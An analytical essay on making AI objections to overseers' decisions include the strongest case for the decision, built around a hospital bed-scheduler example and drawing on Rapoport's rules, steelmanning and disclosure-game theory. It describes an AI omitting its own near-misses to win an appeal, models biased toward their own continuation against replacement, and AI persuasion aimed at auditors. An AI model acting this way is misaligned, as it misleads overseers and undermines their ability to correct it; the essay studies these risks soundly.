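# Requiring AI objections to state the strongest case for the overseers' decision

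## The problem of an AI that argues only its own side

An AI system that works for an organisation has overseers, the people or organisation with authority to direct, correct or stop it. If the system judges one of their decisions to be wrong, it can object by arguing openly against the decision through a channel they permit. An objection can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because the system chooses which facts to include. One proposed remedy is to require the system to first make the strongest case it can for the overseers' decision.

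The overseers are often several parties. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the organisation that deploys the system, its operator and its end user, whose interests may conflict. Developers therefore rank them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's public rules for its models, describes a "chain of command" that gives every instruction a level of authority. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. OpenAI wants its models to follow this order even where some people would disagree with the result. The company argues that if it trained models to choose between instructions based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone.

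*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines a corrigible system as one that stays open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes astray. Corrigibility is attractive because designers can fix their mistakes after they switch a system on, so they don't have to write down all of human morality first. The idea has also reached company policy. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page draft that aims to keep humans in meaningful control.

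An AI can accept correction and still argue about it first, and overseers have good reasons to want the argument. They can be mistaken, and the AI may know things they don't. They can also be self-interested. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper in favour of corrigible systems, concedes that openness to correction lets someone turn an AI away from socially useful goals towards narrow private ones. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in office work, checks whether an agent promptly brings problems and evidence to the person who decides, and whether it volunteers its own possible faults and any facts that would change the other side's decision. An agent could easily report problems promptly but leave out those faults and facts.

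### A hospital and its bed scheduler

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to assign patients to beds, and the overseers decide to return the system to its previous version. The AI sends an objection to a review panel that has seen no evidence and will read nothing else. Six true facts bear on the decision. The first mentions a near-miss, which is an error that could have harmed a patient but did not.

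| Fact | Which side it favours | Did the overseers cite it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) There have been unexplained near-misses, which appear only in the AI's logs | The decision | No |
| (b) Staff cannot predict the AI's plans | The decision | Yes |
| (c) The previous version still holds its certification | The decision | Yes |
| (d) Waiting times fell under the current version | The objection | No |
| (e) Staff override the current version less often | The objection | No |
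| (f) Staff prefer the current version | The objection | No |

The AI submits this:

> Waiting times have fallen under the current version. Staff prefer it to the previous one and override it less often. I ask the panel to reverse the decision.

A panel member who checked each sentence in the AI's objection against the hospital's records would find no error, but would still not know that the system had near-misses or that the nurses who like it cannot predict what it will do next.

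The missing facts also change what the remaining ones mean. Fewer overrides could reflect growing trust, but given (b), they could equally mean that staff cannot tell when a plan has gone wrong, because they cannot predict it, and have given up trying. Shorter waits could be a plain success, or the scheduler could be shortening them by running the wards closer to their limit, which might cause some of the near-misses. The panel cannot raise either concern because it does not know there is anything to ask about.

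The near-misses may well be the best argument for the overseers' decision, but the overseers do not know about them. If the AI leaves them out of its objection, nobody else in the process can add them. How much they should change the panel's view depends on how much more likely they are if the decision is right than if it is wrong.

### How true statements mislead

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. They distinguish it from lying by commission, which is saying something false, and lying by omission, which is passively leaving out something relevant. The hospital objection combines omission with paltering. Similarly, in work on AI, *AVCORP* (2026) distinguishes cherry-picking, which is presenting only favourable evidence, from strategic omission, in which gaps in a true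 account lead the reader to a false conclusion.

Most of these terms imply that the speaker means to deceive, and intent is hard to establish in a person, let alone in a language model. One-sidedness is easier to study. It means leaving out or weakening the evidence and reasons against the speaker's conclusion, whatever the cause, and anyone who has all the facts can look for it in the text.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) did so for language models. Each of its 160 scenarios is structured like the hospital case, with three true facts for a choice and three against it. The researchers had a model summarise the same six facts twice for the same reader. They first asked for neutral decision support, then gave the model an institutional role and an aim, such as raising enrolment, without telling it how to pursue the aim.

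Even when given an aim, the 12 model set-ups included 98.85% of the favourable facts and 98.52% of the adverse ones in their summaries. The slant was in the order and wording. With an aim, the favourable fact came first in roughly 11 more of every 100 favourable-adverse pairs, and all 12 set-ups shifted their language towards the aim, as when a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900".

The near-complete coverage is weak reassurance for the hospital. The researchers asked each model to summarize a list of six facts, so including all six was the obvious way to do the task. The bed scheduler gets no such list, and it could easily leave out its near-misses, which are recorded in the logs among everything else. The finding that a reader who ticks off facts can miss a slant does apply to the hospital, and it is a problem for any rule that tests whether the right facts appear. More hopefully,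 most models showed almost no distortion in legal scenarios, which Giannouris and colleagues tentatively attribute to the field's norms of precision and caution. A formal review might bring out the same restraint.

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) found that people who know they have heard only one side still allow far too little for the other. A panel reading an AI's objection is in the same position, since it knows the objection comes from the objector. Students in the study read background summaries of six legal disputes, in some cases with the arguments of one side only, and guessed how many of 20 jurors who had all read both sides found for the plaintiff. The experimenters reminded them at every case that the jurors had seen more than they had. The average guess was 12.3 jurors after the plaintiff's arguments alone and 9.5 after the defendant's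 alone. When actors delivered longer arguments on video in a later experiment, the gap grew to nearly five jurors.

Seeing only one side also made the students more confident, so they set narrower ranges of uncertainty around their guesses than students who had read both sides, although their guesses were generally less accurate. A coherent story is easier to believe than a conflicted one, even for someone who knows it is coherent because the other side was left out. The bias was worst when both sides had strong arguments, which seems to be true of the hospital case.

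In the last experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half the participants, before they guessed, to rate how strong the other side's arguments would be. That cut the gap from 7.1 jurors to 2.7. Asking the hospital panel to do the same, with no requirement on the AI, would not be enough. The arguments in these experiments added no new facts to the background that everyone had read, so a student could work out roughly what the absent side would say. The hospital panel has no such background. It might guess that the overseers worry about predictability, but it could not deduce a set of near-misses. Someone with access to the logs has to supply them, and unless the hospital appoints an independent investigator, the AI must do it.

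### Why an AI raises the stakes

Lawyers, lobbyists and aggrieved employees also select their evidence, but with an AI the difference in knowledge between speaker and reader may be much larger. The bed scheduler has a record of every plan it made, while the panel has one short document. Asking the AI to explain itself does not remove this difference. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a fluent rationale can make people more willing to accept a recommendation even if it doesn't show the real basis, since a model's written reasoning can omit factors that influenced its answer.

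AI systems are also very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people use text chats to try to change members of the public's views on British policy questions. The people included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They were paid to prepare and offered cash bonuses for doing well. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something neutral. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

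The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they gave. They averaged 294 words a reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters, who had since been coached. The AI advantage was also larger with people who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points, against 5.4 with those who knew more), and a panel that has seen no evidence is in the position of the less informed group. These were conversations with the public about politics, though, and a panel that reads one written objection may be harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

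The hospital AI's case is further complicated because the decision is about the AI itself. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes a model's advice in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an organisation compares the system it uses with a replacement that scores slightly better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement. The scores were identical, so a model that relied only on the evidence would give the same advice in both roles.

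Of the 23 models, 13 reversed their advice to suit their role in more than 40% of scenarios. When playing the system in use, biased models often raised switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had never mentioned. When playing the replacement, they were given the same figures but dismissed those costs as negligible. The reversals clustered where the replacement was less than two percentage points better, so a good case could be made for either choice. Some caution from an incumbent is reasonable, since in a neutral version of the test, models with no stake also tended to keep the old system when the gain was small. But the most biased models' advice tracked the neutral verdict only when they played the replacement.

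The results show that many models' reasons follow the role they occupy, but they do not establish that any model wants to survive, because a prompt assigned these roles. The rate also varied, from 77.7% for one version of xAI's Grok 4 down to 3.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The low figure is not entirely reassuring, because in a further test with real benchmark results, Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with weaker scores. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that it was deferring when it should have been weighing the evidence. An AI like that would not give its overseers one-sided objections, but only because it would not object at all.

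*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a corrigible superintelligence as one that accepts constraints it could overcome. An AI could overcome a constraint without breaking any rule by talking its overseers out of it. Nate Soares and colleagues seem to have anticipated this problem in their 2015 definition of corrigibility, the best-known one, which includes non-deception among its conditions, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). It is less clear whether an AI would violate that condition by selecting true statements that favor its own side.

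### The requirement and what it has to achieve

Under the proposed requirement, an AI system that objects to its overseers' decision must first state the strongest case for that decision. This statement is called the opposing case. Rapoport's rules, steelmanning and the ideological Turing test each offer a standard for how good it has to be. In the hospital, an AI that repeated (b) and (c) would have given the overseers' own case accurately, but not the strongest case, which includes the near-misses.

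The requirement's value depends partly on whether anyone can check that an AI has met it. The hospital panel cannot check this on its own, because the fact most likely to be missing is one the panel has never heard of. The overseers could confirm that the AI had stated their reasons fairly, but they have not heard of that fact either.

The requirement also might not make objections less one-sided. An AI that has to mention the near-misses might give them one clause after three paragraphs on waiting times. Including an opposing case might even make matters worse, if seeming fair led the panel to trust the rest of the objection more than they should.

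An AI might meet the wording of the requirement without serving its purpose. The bed scheduler, for example, could write, "The best argument for going back is that the previous version still holds its certification," and then move on to the waiting times. The previous version does hold its certification, but that may not be the best argument, and a panel that doesn't know about the near-misses has no reason to doubt that it is.

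## Rapoport's rules, steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

Rapoport's rules, steelmanning and the ideological Turing test are ways for someone to state a view they reject. People devised them for arguments with other people. They differ on what counts as a good statement and who judges it, so an AI could satisfy one and fail another.

### Rapoport's rules

Anatol Rapoport was a mathematician who took up peace research after the Second World War. In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) he sorted conflicts by their aim. People in a fight want to hurt each other, players in a game want to outwit each other, and opponents in a debate want to change each other's minds. He proposed three principles for debates and hoped that the United States and the Soviet Union might use them.

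The first principle is to show the opponent that you have heard and understood them. Rapoport took the method from the psychologist Carl Rogers: each person states the other's position to the other's satisfaction. The second is to identify the "region of validity" of the opponent's position, the conditions under which it would be right. Rapoport thought nearly every opinion has such a region. For example, the claim that black is white is true of a photographic negative. The third is to assume similarity, by looking in yourself for the faults you see in the opponent and crediting the opponent with some of the honesty and intelligence you see in yourself.

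In *Three Modes of Conflict*, a lecture given in Hiroshima, Rapoport (1978) turned the first two principles into a procedure. One side states the other's case, asks whether it has done so well, and tries again until the other side says yes. It must then state the conditions under which the other side would be right before it may argue for itself.

Rapoport expected the restatement to give each speaker some idea of what it is like to hold the opposing view, and to make the listener respect an opponent who had understood them. The listener would also have to say "yes" to that opponent at least once, which Rapoport thought mattered a great deal psychologically. Once both sides have stated the conditions, much of the remaining argument is about whether those conditions hold, and people find it easier to agree on facts than on what is just.

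The person who holds the view decides whether the restatement is good enough. Rapoport was explicit that the speaker's own sense of having understood does not count. A restatement can therefore pass while leaving out every argument that the person who holds the view has never thought of.

The best-known version of the rules is by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Rapoport's Rules*, Dennett (2013) tells critics to start by restating the target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." They should then list points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mention anything they have learned from the target. They may criticise only after completing these steps.

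Dennett wrote this version from memory of a lost correspondence with Rapoport, and it differs from the original. It sets a higher standard for the restatement, which the holder of the view must now prefer to their own. It also omits the step of stating the conditions under which that view would be right. This is a loss for the hospital panel, which could check those conditions. The assumption of similarity is missing too, but that matters less, because an AI that told its overseers how much it had in common with them would be hard to distinguish from one that was flattering them.

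### Steelmanning

A straw man is a weak version of an opponent's argument that a critic presents in order to refute it. A steelman is the strongest version the critic can construct, whether or not any opponent has made it.

The practice comes from the principle of charity, which tells an interpreter to read what someone says in the most rational way available. The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle in the late 1950s. In his example, Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March and married Boadicea. Wilson took Charles to mean the person who makes the most of these statements true, which is Julius Caesar, even though he didn't marry Boadicea. W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson later applied the idea to interpretation in general.

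Charity, in this sense, helps an interpreter work out what somebody meant. Steelmanning goes further, because it allows someone to repair the argument, replace its premises or add evidence that its proponents never had. The only test of the result is how strong the argument is, which somebody has to judge on the merits. The proponents don't have to approve it.

The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call the practice "iron-manning". In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), they argue that people are most likely to reach the truth by arguing with the most capable opponent, so it is worth constructing one if none turns up. They add that charity can help underrepresented groups get a hearing and lets teachers show students what a half-formed point could become. The hospital panel needs the practice for the first reason, because the overseers have not seen the logs and so are less capable opponents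 than they could be.

### The ideological Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge talks to a person and a machine without seeing either, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted the test to political argument in a 2011 post on Econlib. He was responding to another economist, Paul Krugman, who had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted this claim and pointed out that one could measure it.

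Caplan's design puts him in a chat room with five liberals with social science doctorates. Liberal readers question all six for an hour and vote on who is not really a liberal. Krugman then does the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more people than Krugman would.

Caplan took the idea behind the test from John Stuart Mill's maxim, "He who knows only his own side of the case knows little of that." He considered passing the test a sign of objectivity and wisdom. He also thought a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be right if nearly everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing. On that reasoning, an AI's objection would deserve a little more belief if the AI could present its overseers' view convincingly. Caplan admitted that the criterion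 is imperfect, especially for idiosyncratic views, and that a fair contest should compare people from the same field.

The choice of voters matters. One reader of Caplan's post suspected that a liberal imitating a conservative would find it much easier to fool fellow liberals than to fool conservatives. Like those liberals, the hospital panel does not hold the view being imitated and may not know how people who hold it talk, so it could easily accept an imitation that the overseers would spot at once.

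### Three opposing cases for the hospital

The hospital's overseers gave two reasons for returning the bed scheduler to its previous version: (b) staff cannot predict its plans, and (c) the previous version still holds its certification. The near-misses, fact (a), appear only in the AI's logs. An AI that followed Rapoport's procedure might open its objection like this:

> The overseers want to return to the previous version because staff cannot predict what the current version will do, and because the previous version is still certified. They have read this summary and agree that it is fair. They would be right if unpredictable plans were exposing patients to errors that staff could not catch in time.

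An AI that had to produce a steelman might write:

> The overseers did not give the strongest reason for going back to the previous version. My logs contain unexplained near-misses. Staff cannot predict my plans, so they may not catch the next error before it reaches a patient. The previous version is still certified, so the hospital has an approved system to run while it investigates.

For an ideological Turing test, the AI would have to write as one of the overseers:

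> We answer for what happens on these wards, and our staff cannot tell what the scheduler will do next. We should not keep running it when we could switch tomorrow to a version that still holds its certification.

The overseers would recognise (b) and (c) in all three passages, but the panel would learn about the near-misses only from the steelman. The Rapoport version comes close, because its last sentence gives a condition under which the decision would be right, and a careful panel member might ask whether any such errors had occurred. But the AI chose that condition, and the overseers would probably have been just as satisfied with a blander one, such as "They would be right if certification mattered more than waiting times."

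The ideological Turing test fails to bring out the near-misses, and it also gives the AI a reason to leave them out, even though they are the best argument for the overseers' side. No overseer knows about them, so if the AI's imitation mentioned them, any real overseer among the voters would see immediately that the writer had read the logs, and the AI would fail the test.

| Standard | The text succeeds if | Who can tell | Effect on the near-misses |
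|---|---|---|---|
| Rapoport's rules | The overseers agree that it states their case | The overseers | The AI can leave them out |
| Dennett's version | The overseers wish they had put it that way | The overseers | They would help, but good phrasing might be enough |
| Steelmanning | Nobody could make a stronger case | Someone who has all the evidence | The AI must include them |
| Ideological Turing test | The overseers take it for the work of a colleague | The overseers | Including them gives the AI away |

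The standards that are easy to check therefore do not require an objection to include the fact the panel most needs. Steelmanning does, but it is the hardest to check.

### When a steelman replaces the real reasons

A steelman can also mislead. In the hospital, it could lead the panel to think that the overseers had studied the AI's safety record when they had not.

Aikin and Casey argue that improving someone's argument can be as much of a fallacy as weakening it. In one of their examples, a 2012 television interview, the journalist Lesley Stahl asked Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in Congress, how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor wrongly denied that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that tax rates were much lower at the end of Reagan's presidency than at the start. This claim was far more defensible,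 but Cantor had not made it. Replacing his argument with this stronger one, an "iron man", also made a straw man of Stahl, because it made her accurate question look ignorant.

The same thing could happen in the hospital. Suppose a nurse has told the panel that the overseers made their decision on little evidence. After reading the AI's steelman, the panel might think the nurse had overlooked a serious safety problem, even though the nurse had described the overseers' reasoning correctly. If the overseers actually chose the previous version because its supplier had offered them a discount, the steelman would help them hide that.

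Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) cites the iron man as a reason to treat steelmanning as dishonest representation. That conclusion seems too strong. The trouble in the Cantor case came from presenting the improved argument as Cantor's own and then using it against Stahl. An AI can avoid this by saying which reasons the overseers gave and which it added, as the hospital steelman does in its first sentence. The panel can then ask separately whether the overseers decided carefully and whether they decided correctly.

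Aikin and Casey's other reasons for calling an iron man fallacious include that it can take time from more important matters and can encourage people to keep making bad arguments. An AI that wrote a full steelman of every decision it disputed, however trivial, would soon exhaust a panel. And overseers who knew that the AI would always supply the best case for their decisions would have less reason to work one out themselves.

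Their paper also describes the "weak man", in which a critic refutes the weakest of an opponent's actual arguments, without necessarily distorting it, and implies that this defeats the whole case. The bed scheduler would be doing this if it answered only the point about certification. Rapoport's procedure offers some protection, because the overseers would notice that their point about predictability was missing, though they would not notice that the near-misses were missing too.

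### Reciting a view without understanding it

The economist Noah Smith argued on the blog Noahpinion that people can pass an ideological Turing test without understanding anything. He compared it to the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Smith thinks an ideology has a limited set of questions and answers, so an impostor can memorise them. As an example, he copied an answer about human action from the website of the Mises Institute, which promotes the Austrian school of economics. The answer made no sense to him, but he thought that with a little rewording it had a decent chance of beating a real believer who had studied the website less carefully.

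One of Smith's readers replied that the complaint would apply to almost any exam, and another that mathematics professors deal with it by changing a question until memorised answers no longer fit. Smith had also cited the physicist Alan Sokal, who got a deliberately nonsensical paper into a cultural studies journal. Readers recalled that the editors said they had published it because a physicist had written it, which would mean that Sokal had not passed as an insider. Smith later wondered whether anyone who had passed such a test could credibly claim not to understand the view. He also agreed that trying to understand one's opponents is good.

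The objection is stronger for language models than for people, because a model can imitate almost any style of argument with little effort. But the panel mainly needs information, and an AI that listed the near-misses without understanding why they would worry anyone would still have provided it. The greater danger is an account that sounds complete but isn't. The bed scheduler could write a moving paragraph about predictability from general knowledge of hospitals without ever consulting its own logs.

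Smith also complained that, in practice, people who invoke the test demand that an opponent adopt their terms and premises before the argument starts. He thought debates often go better when each side argues in its own terms. An AI that had to describe the hospital's problem only in the overseers' terms, as one of predictability and certification, would have trouble introducing a safety record they had never considered.

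A stricter test would close some of these gaps. *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)*, an online essay, adds four conditions to Caplan's test:

- The person leaves out no relevant information and uses no other rhetorical tricks.
- They do not make the other side look irrational.
- They can keep this up through a long debate with experts who question them closely.
- They can answer every argument that they would themselves use against the view.

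The ban on omissions would require the bed scheduler to mention the near-misses, and expert questioning might reveal them if the experts could read the logs. But including the last condition in a rule for AI objections would be a mistake. The essay concludes that nobody can pass while holding a knockdown argument against the view. A commenter replied that a person who understands the other side may then fail because that side is wrong or doesn't know something. If a hospital required the AI to pass this test before objecting, the AI couldn't object when the overseers had made an obvious mistake.

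*Rhetoric: Discovery and Change*, a 1970 textbook by Richard Young, Alton Becker and Kenneth Pike, turned Rapoport's principles into a plan for written arguments, which became known as Rogerian argument. The writer first shows that they understand the opponent's position and states the contexts in which it may be valid. They then state their own position and the contexts in which it is valid, and explain how the opponent would benefit from adopting parts of it. The proposed requirement would have an AI write something close to this.

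Lisa Ede, a professor of writing, objected in 1984 that the plan looked suspiciously like a conventional adversarial essay. Rogers had asked for real acceptance of the other person, and Ede thought such principles must be "deeply internalized or they become mere techniques". Young replied that he knew of no earlier method for disputes in which the usual techniques make people more hostile. He later admitted that the 1970 version may have been flawed.

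Ede's warning anticipates compliance that is only a formality. A panel that sees only a document cannot tell whether the AI has internalised anything, but it may not need to. Rogers and Rapoport wanted the exercise to change the person doing it, and mere technique defeats that purpose. The panel, however, wants to know what is in the logs, so a technique that reliably brought out the near-misses would be enough.

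### Arguing with people who are in charge

Other critics thought the method suited people who already had power. Phyllis Lassner, a professor of women's studies, reported in 1990 that one of her students "hated" Rogerian argument. The student thought women are entitled to their anger and that others should hear about it. Lassner argued that the method can be as inhibiting as any other for women who have learned that they are not "worthy opponents". She and her students particularly disliked the advice to describe both positions in neutral words. Catherine Lamb, who taught English, wrote in 1991 that Rogerian argument had "always felt too much like giving in", and she wanted a theory of power to come first.

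An AI that objects is addressing people who can retrain it or switch it off. The comparison with Lassner's students is imperfect, though, because they had interests and feelings that the method muted, and whether an AI has any is disputed. The bed scheduler also knows much more about the near-misses than its overseers do. Having to argue the overseers' side first is a burden, but it makes the AI share what it knows. Neutral wording would also help the panel, because Giannouris and colleagues found that the slant of AI summaries lay mostly in their order and phrasing.

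A model as deferential as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in the tests by Migliarini and colleagues might give up sound objections if it had to begin each one by making the best case for its overseers' decision.

Rapoport's procedure also gives the overseers a veto, because the AI may not argue its own case until they accept its statement of theirs. Rapoport was confident that they would eventually accept it, since people must agree with their own arguments if someone presents them well. But overseers who would rather not hear the objection could keep rejecting the AI's statement.

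In *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper*, Marshall Wood (1961) agreed with Rapoport's principles for disputes between individuals but noted that they assume both sides want to resolve the conflict and have similar minds. He did not think either was true of the United States and the Soviet Union. He added that people who represent a nation must answer to a constituency, some part of which will criticise every move. Hospital managers likewise answer to a board and perhaps to a regulator, so they might hesitate to approve even a fair summary of their case if it exposed a weakness. Wood also remarked that the principles are hard to follow even under the best conditions, and cited Rapoport's comments on one of Wood's own papers as evidence.

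Rapoport came to accept that his method had limits. In a 1968 paper, written in anger at the Vietnam War, he said that every method, like every proposition, has a region of validity. He no longer believed that people could have this kind of conversation with a state at war, which he saw as a system that follows its own rules. Read (1969), in *Critical Evaluation of Rapoport's Paper*, replied that human beings were still in charge of such systems. Both points matter when the overseer is an organisation. A hospital cannot feel understood, so the procedure only works if the hospital names particular people who are able and free to confirm that the AI has understood its case.

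A neutral person could remove the overseers' veto. Rogers suggested in 1951 that a third party could listen to each side and clarify its views for the other, and Young thought in 1992 that mediation was the most promising approach when two sides are bitterly opposed. In the hospital, whenever the overseers refuse to approve the AI's summary, the panel could appoint someone to rule on whether it is fair. If that person could also read the logs, they might find the near-misses.

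### Whether fairness makes an objection more persuasive

Rapoport designed his rules for two opponents who are trying to convince each other. He did not count the arguments of lawyers in court or party leaders in parliament as genuine debates, because the speakers are addressing a judge, a jury or the voters. Young, Becker and Pike also meant their method for two parties, and thought it would be out of place in an American criminal trial, where a defence lawyer is unlikely to concede that the client is guilty.

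Rapoport had in mind a situation like that of an AI that objects directly to the overseers, who then decide for themselves. The bed scheduler writes instead to a panel, which makes the decision. Most of the benefits he expected, such as respect and a willingness to listen, would arise between the scheduler and the overseers. The panel would benefit only from the content of the opposing case.

It might also be easier to win over. Dennett claims that following the rules makes a target immediately receptive to criticism, because the critic has shown that they understand the target's position and has shown good judgment by agreeing with parts of it. His evidence is personal. Before publishing a book attacking philosopher Robert Kane's view of free will, Dennett sent him the draft chapter, and Kane wrote back that he found the treatment generally fair and was grateful for it. Dennett admits that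 other targets were less cordial and that some criticism is harder to bear the fairer it seems. Experiments on role reversal, in which people state each other's positions, have also found that the effect depends on the issue and the situation.

Even if Dennett is right, both of his reasons are about the critic and don't depend on the criticism being correct. Among people, a fair restatement may still be a reasonable sign of a good critic, because it takes effort to understand a view one dislikes. A language model can produce a respectful summary of almost anything in seconds, so its restatement gives the panel much weaker evidence. If the panel responds to it anyway, the requirement will make the AI more persuasive whether or not its objection is sound.

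How much that matters depends on what the AI puts in the opposing case. A panel that has read about the near-misses may trust the AI more, but it also has the best evidence against the AI's objection. A panel that has read only about the certification may trust the AI more without having that evidence. Dennett notes that a failed heroic effort to find a defensible reading of an author can do more damage than "an angry hatchet job". Suppose the bed scheduler says it has looked for the best case for going back, presents the certification and shows that it isn't worth the longer waits. The panel could reasonably conclude that the overseers have no case left, which would leave them worse off than if the AI had never mentioned their side.

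## What theory predicts when an advocate must argue the other side

Since around 1980, economists have studied disclosure games, in which an advocate may leave things out but may not lie. The advocate holds some evidence and wants a listener to reach a particular conclusion. The listener knows this and has to decide what to infer from any missing evidence. An AI that objects to a decision is in much the same position as the advocate, so these models give some idea of when it would help to make the AI argue the other side.

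### When silence gives an advocate away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can say "at least three" or say nothing, but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three", and the same goes for every other number above zero. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six. Since buyers always assume the worst that fits the statement, the seller does best to give the true number. Economists call this unravelling.

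Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows many facts about a product and can report or hide each one. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by acting differently, the buyer suspects that anything left out is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

Suppose a hospital's bed scheduler filed every objection on a form with a space for its number of near-misses, and the hospital could check the entry. A scheduler with a clean record would write zero, so the panel would infer from a blank that the number was bad. If this worked, the hospital would not need to make the scheduler argue for its overseers.

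Both results rest on strong assumptions. Grossman's buyers know how big the box is and know that the seller knows what is in it. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested modeling a salesman with an unknown number of facts, but did not do so himself.

### Why the panel cannot interpret the silence

The hospital panel has never heard of the near-misses, so it doesn't know what the AI could be withholding. It could assume the worst, but the worst case consistent with the AI's silence might be a string of deaths. A panel that reasoned this way would reject every objection, including those from an AI whose logs are clean but that can't prove it.

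In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, a speaker has either one piece of evidence or none, and one with bad evidence can pretend to have none. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme in such models is that unravelling fails when listeners are unsure how much evidence the speaker has and the speaker cannot prove a lack of it.

Listeners' expectations therefore matter a great deal. In *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, the economist Daniel Rappoport (2025) proves that a speaker always does better if the listener believes the speaker has less evidence. (His work is unrelated to Rapoport's rules.) Rappoport cites a finding that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence, presumably because they notice which tests the prosecution hasn't mentioned. The bed scheduler would likewise benefit if the panel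 didn't know about its logs. The hospital could easily remove some of that advantage by giving the panel a list of the records the AI keeps.

Even a suspicious reader can draw the wrong conclusion from what an advocate leaves out. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play a disclosure game in which one model makes a case and another decides which claims to pay to check. In their illustration, an insurance claim leaves out the patient's risk factors. The screening model notices the omission, but wrongly associates it with severe complaints and assesses the claim too favourably. They also found that models that were good at making a case were often worse at judging one.

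An advocate's omissions matter less if someone on the other side can supply what is missing. Milgrom and John Roberts studied this possibility in 1986. According to the summary of their work in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a sophisticated decision-maker draws inferences from what people conceal, while an unsophisticated one learns only what somebody says. The unsophisticated one gains from hearing parties with conflicting interests, because one party may want to reveal what another hides. The hospital's overseers have the opposing interests this requires, but they have not seen the logs. Giving them access might accomplish as much as making the AI argue their side.

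### What the missing facts are worth

Adding invented numbers to the hospital case shows how much an opposing argument can correct. Suppose the panel starts at even odds that the overseers' decision is right. Each fact shifts those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the fact is if the side it favours is right than if the other side is. The ratios in favour of the decision are 4 for the near-misses (a), 2 for the unpredictable plans (b) and 1.25 for the certification (c). The ratios against it are 5 for the shorter waits (d), 2 for the fewer overrides (e) and 1.25 for the staff's preference (f).

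If the facts are independent, the panel can multiply the ratios on each side and divide one product by the other. That gives the odds that the decision is right, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

| What the panel reads | Odds that the decision is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All six facts | 10 ÷ 12.5 = 0.8 | 44% |
| Only d, e and f | 1 ÷ 12.5 = 0.08 | 7% |
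| d, e and f, plus c | 1.25 ÷ 12.5 = 0.1 | 9% |
| d, e and f, plus b and c | 2.5 ÷ 12.5 = 0.2 | 17% |
| d, e and f, plus a | 4 ÷ 12.5 = 0.32 | 24% |

The full evidence slightly favours the AI, so its objection is reasonable. But presenting only one side makes a close call look nearly certain. Restating the overseers' own reasons, (b) and (c), takes the panel to 17%. The near-misses alone move the panel more than (b) and (c) combined, which supports asking the AI for the strongest case for the overseers' decision rather than a faithful summary of their reasons.

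Even so, if an AI honestly gives only the single best argument for the decision, the panel puts the chance that the decision is right at 24%, well short of the 44% it would reach with all six facts. That gap could change the outcome. Suppose the panel thinks an injured patient is much worse than a longer wait, so it will overturn the decision only if that chance is below 30%. It would let the decision stand if it had all six facts, but overturn it if it had only the AI's three plus the near-misses. The "strongest case" therefore has to mean all the substantial arguments for the decision, because an AI required to give only the strongest argument can comply in good faith and still mislead the panel.

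Assuming independence probably makes the objection look stronger than it is, because the unpredictable plans may have caused the drop in overrides. A panel that knew this might give (e) no weight, which would change (e)'s ratio from 2 to 1 and raise the probability that the decision is right from 44% to 62%. The panel can make that correction only if it has read (b), and an AI that reported the near-misses as its one opposing argument would have left (b) out.

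### How a token opposing case can mislead

A panel that reads only (d), (e) and (f) can see that it has heard one side, and it can adjust its 7% estimate for what it hasn't heard. If it knew that schedulers keep a safety record, and that a scheduler with a clean record would say so and prove it, then the AI's silence about its record would be as strong evidence as the near-misses themselves. The panel would multiply the odds by 4 and arrive at 24%. A panel less sure of these things should use a factor between 1 and 4.

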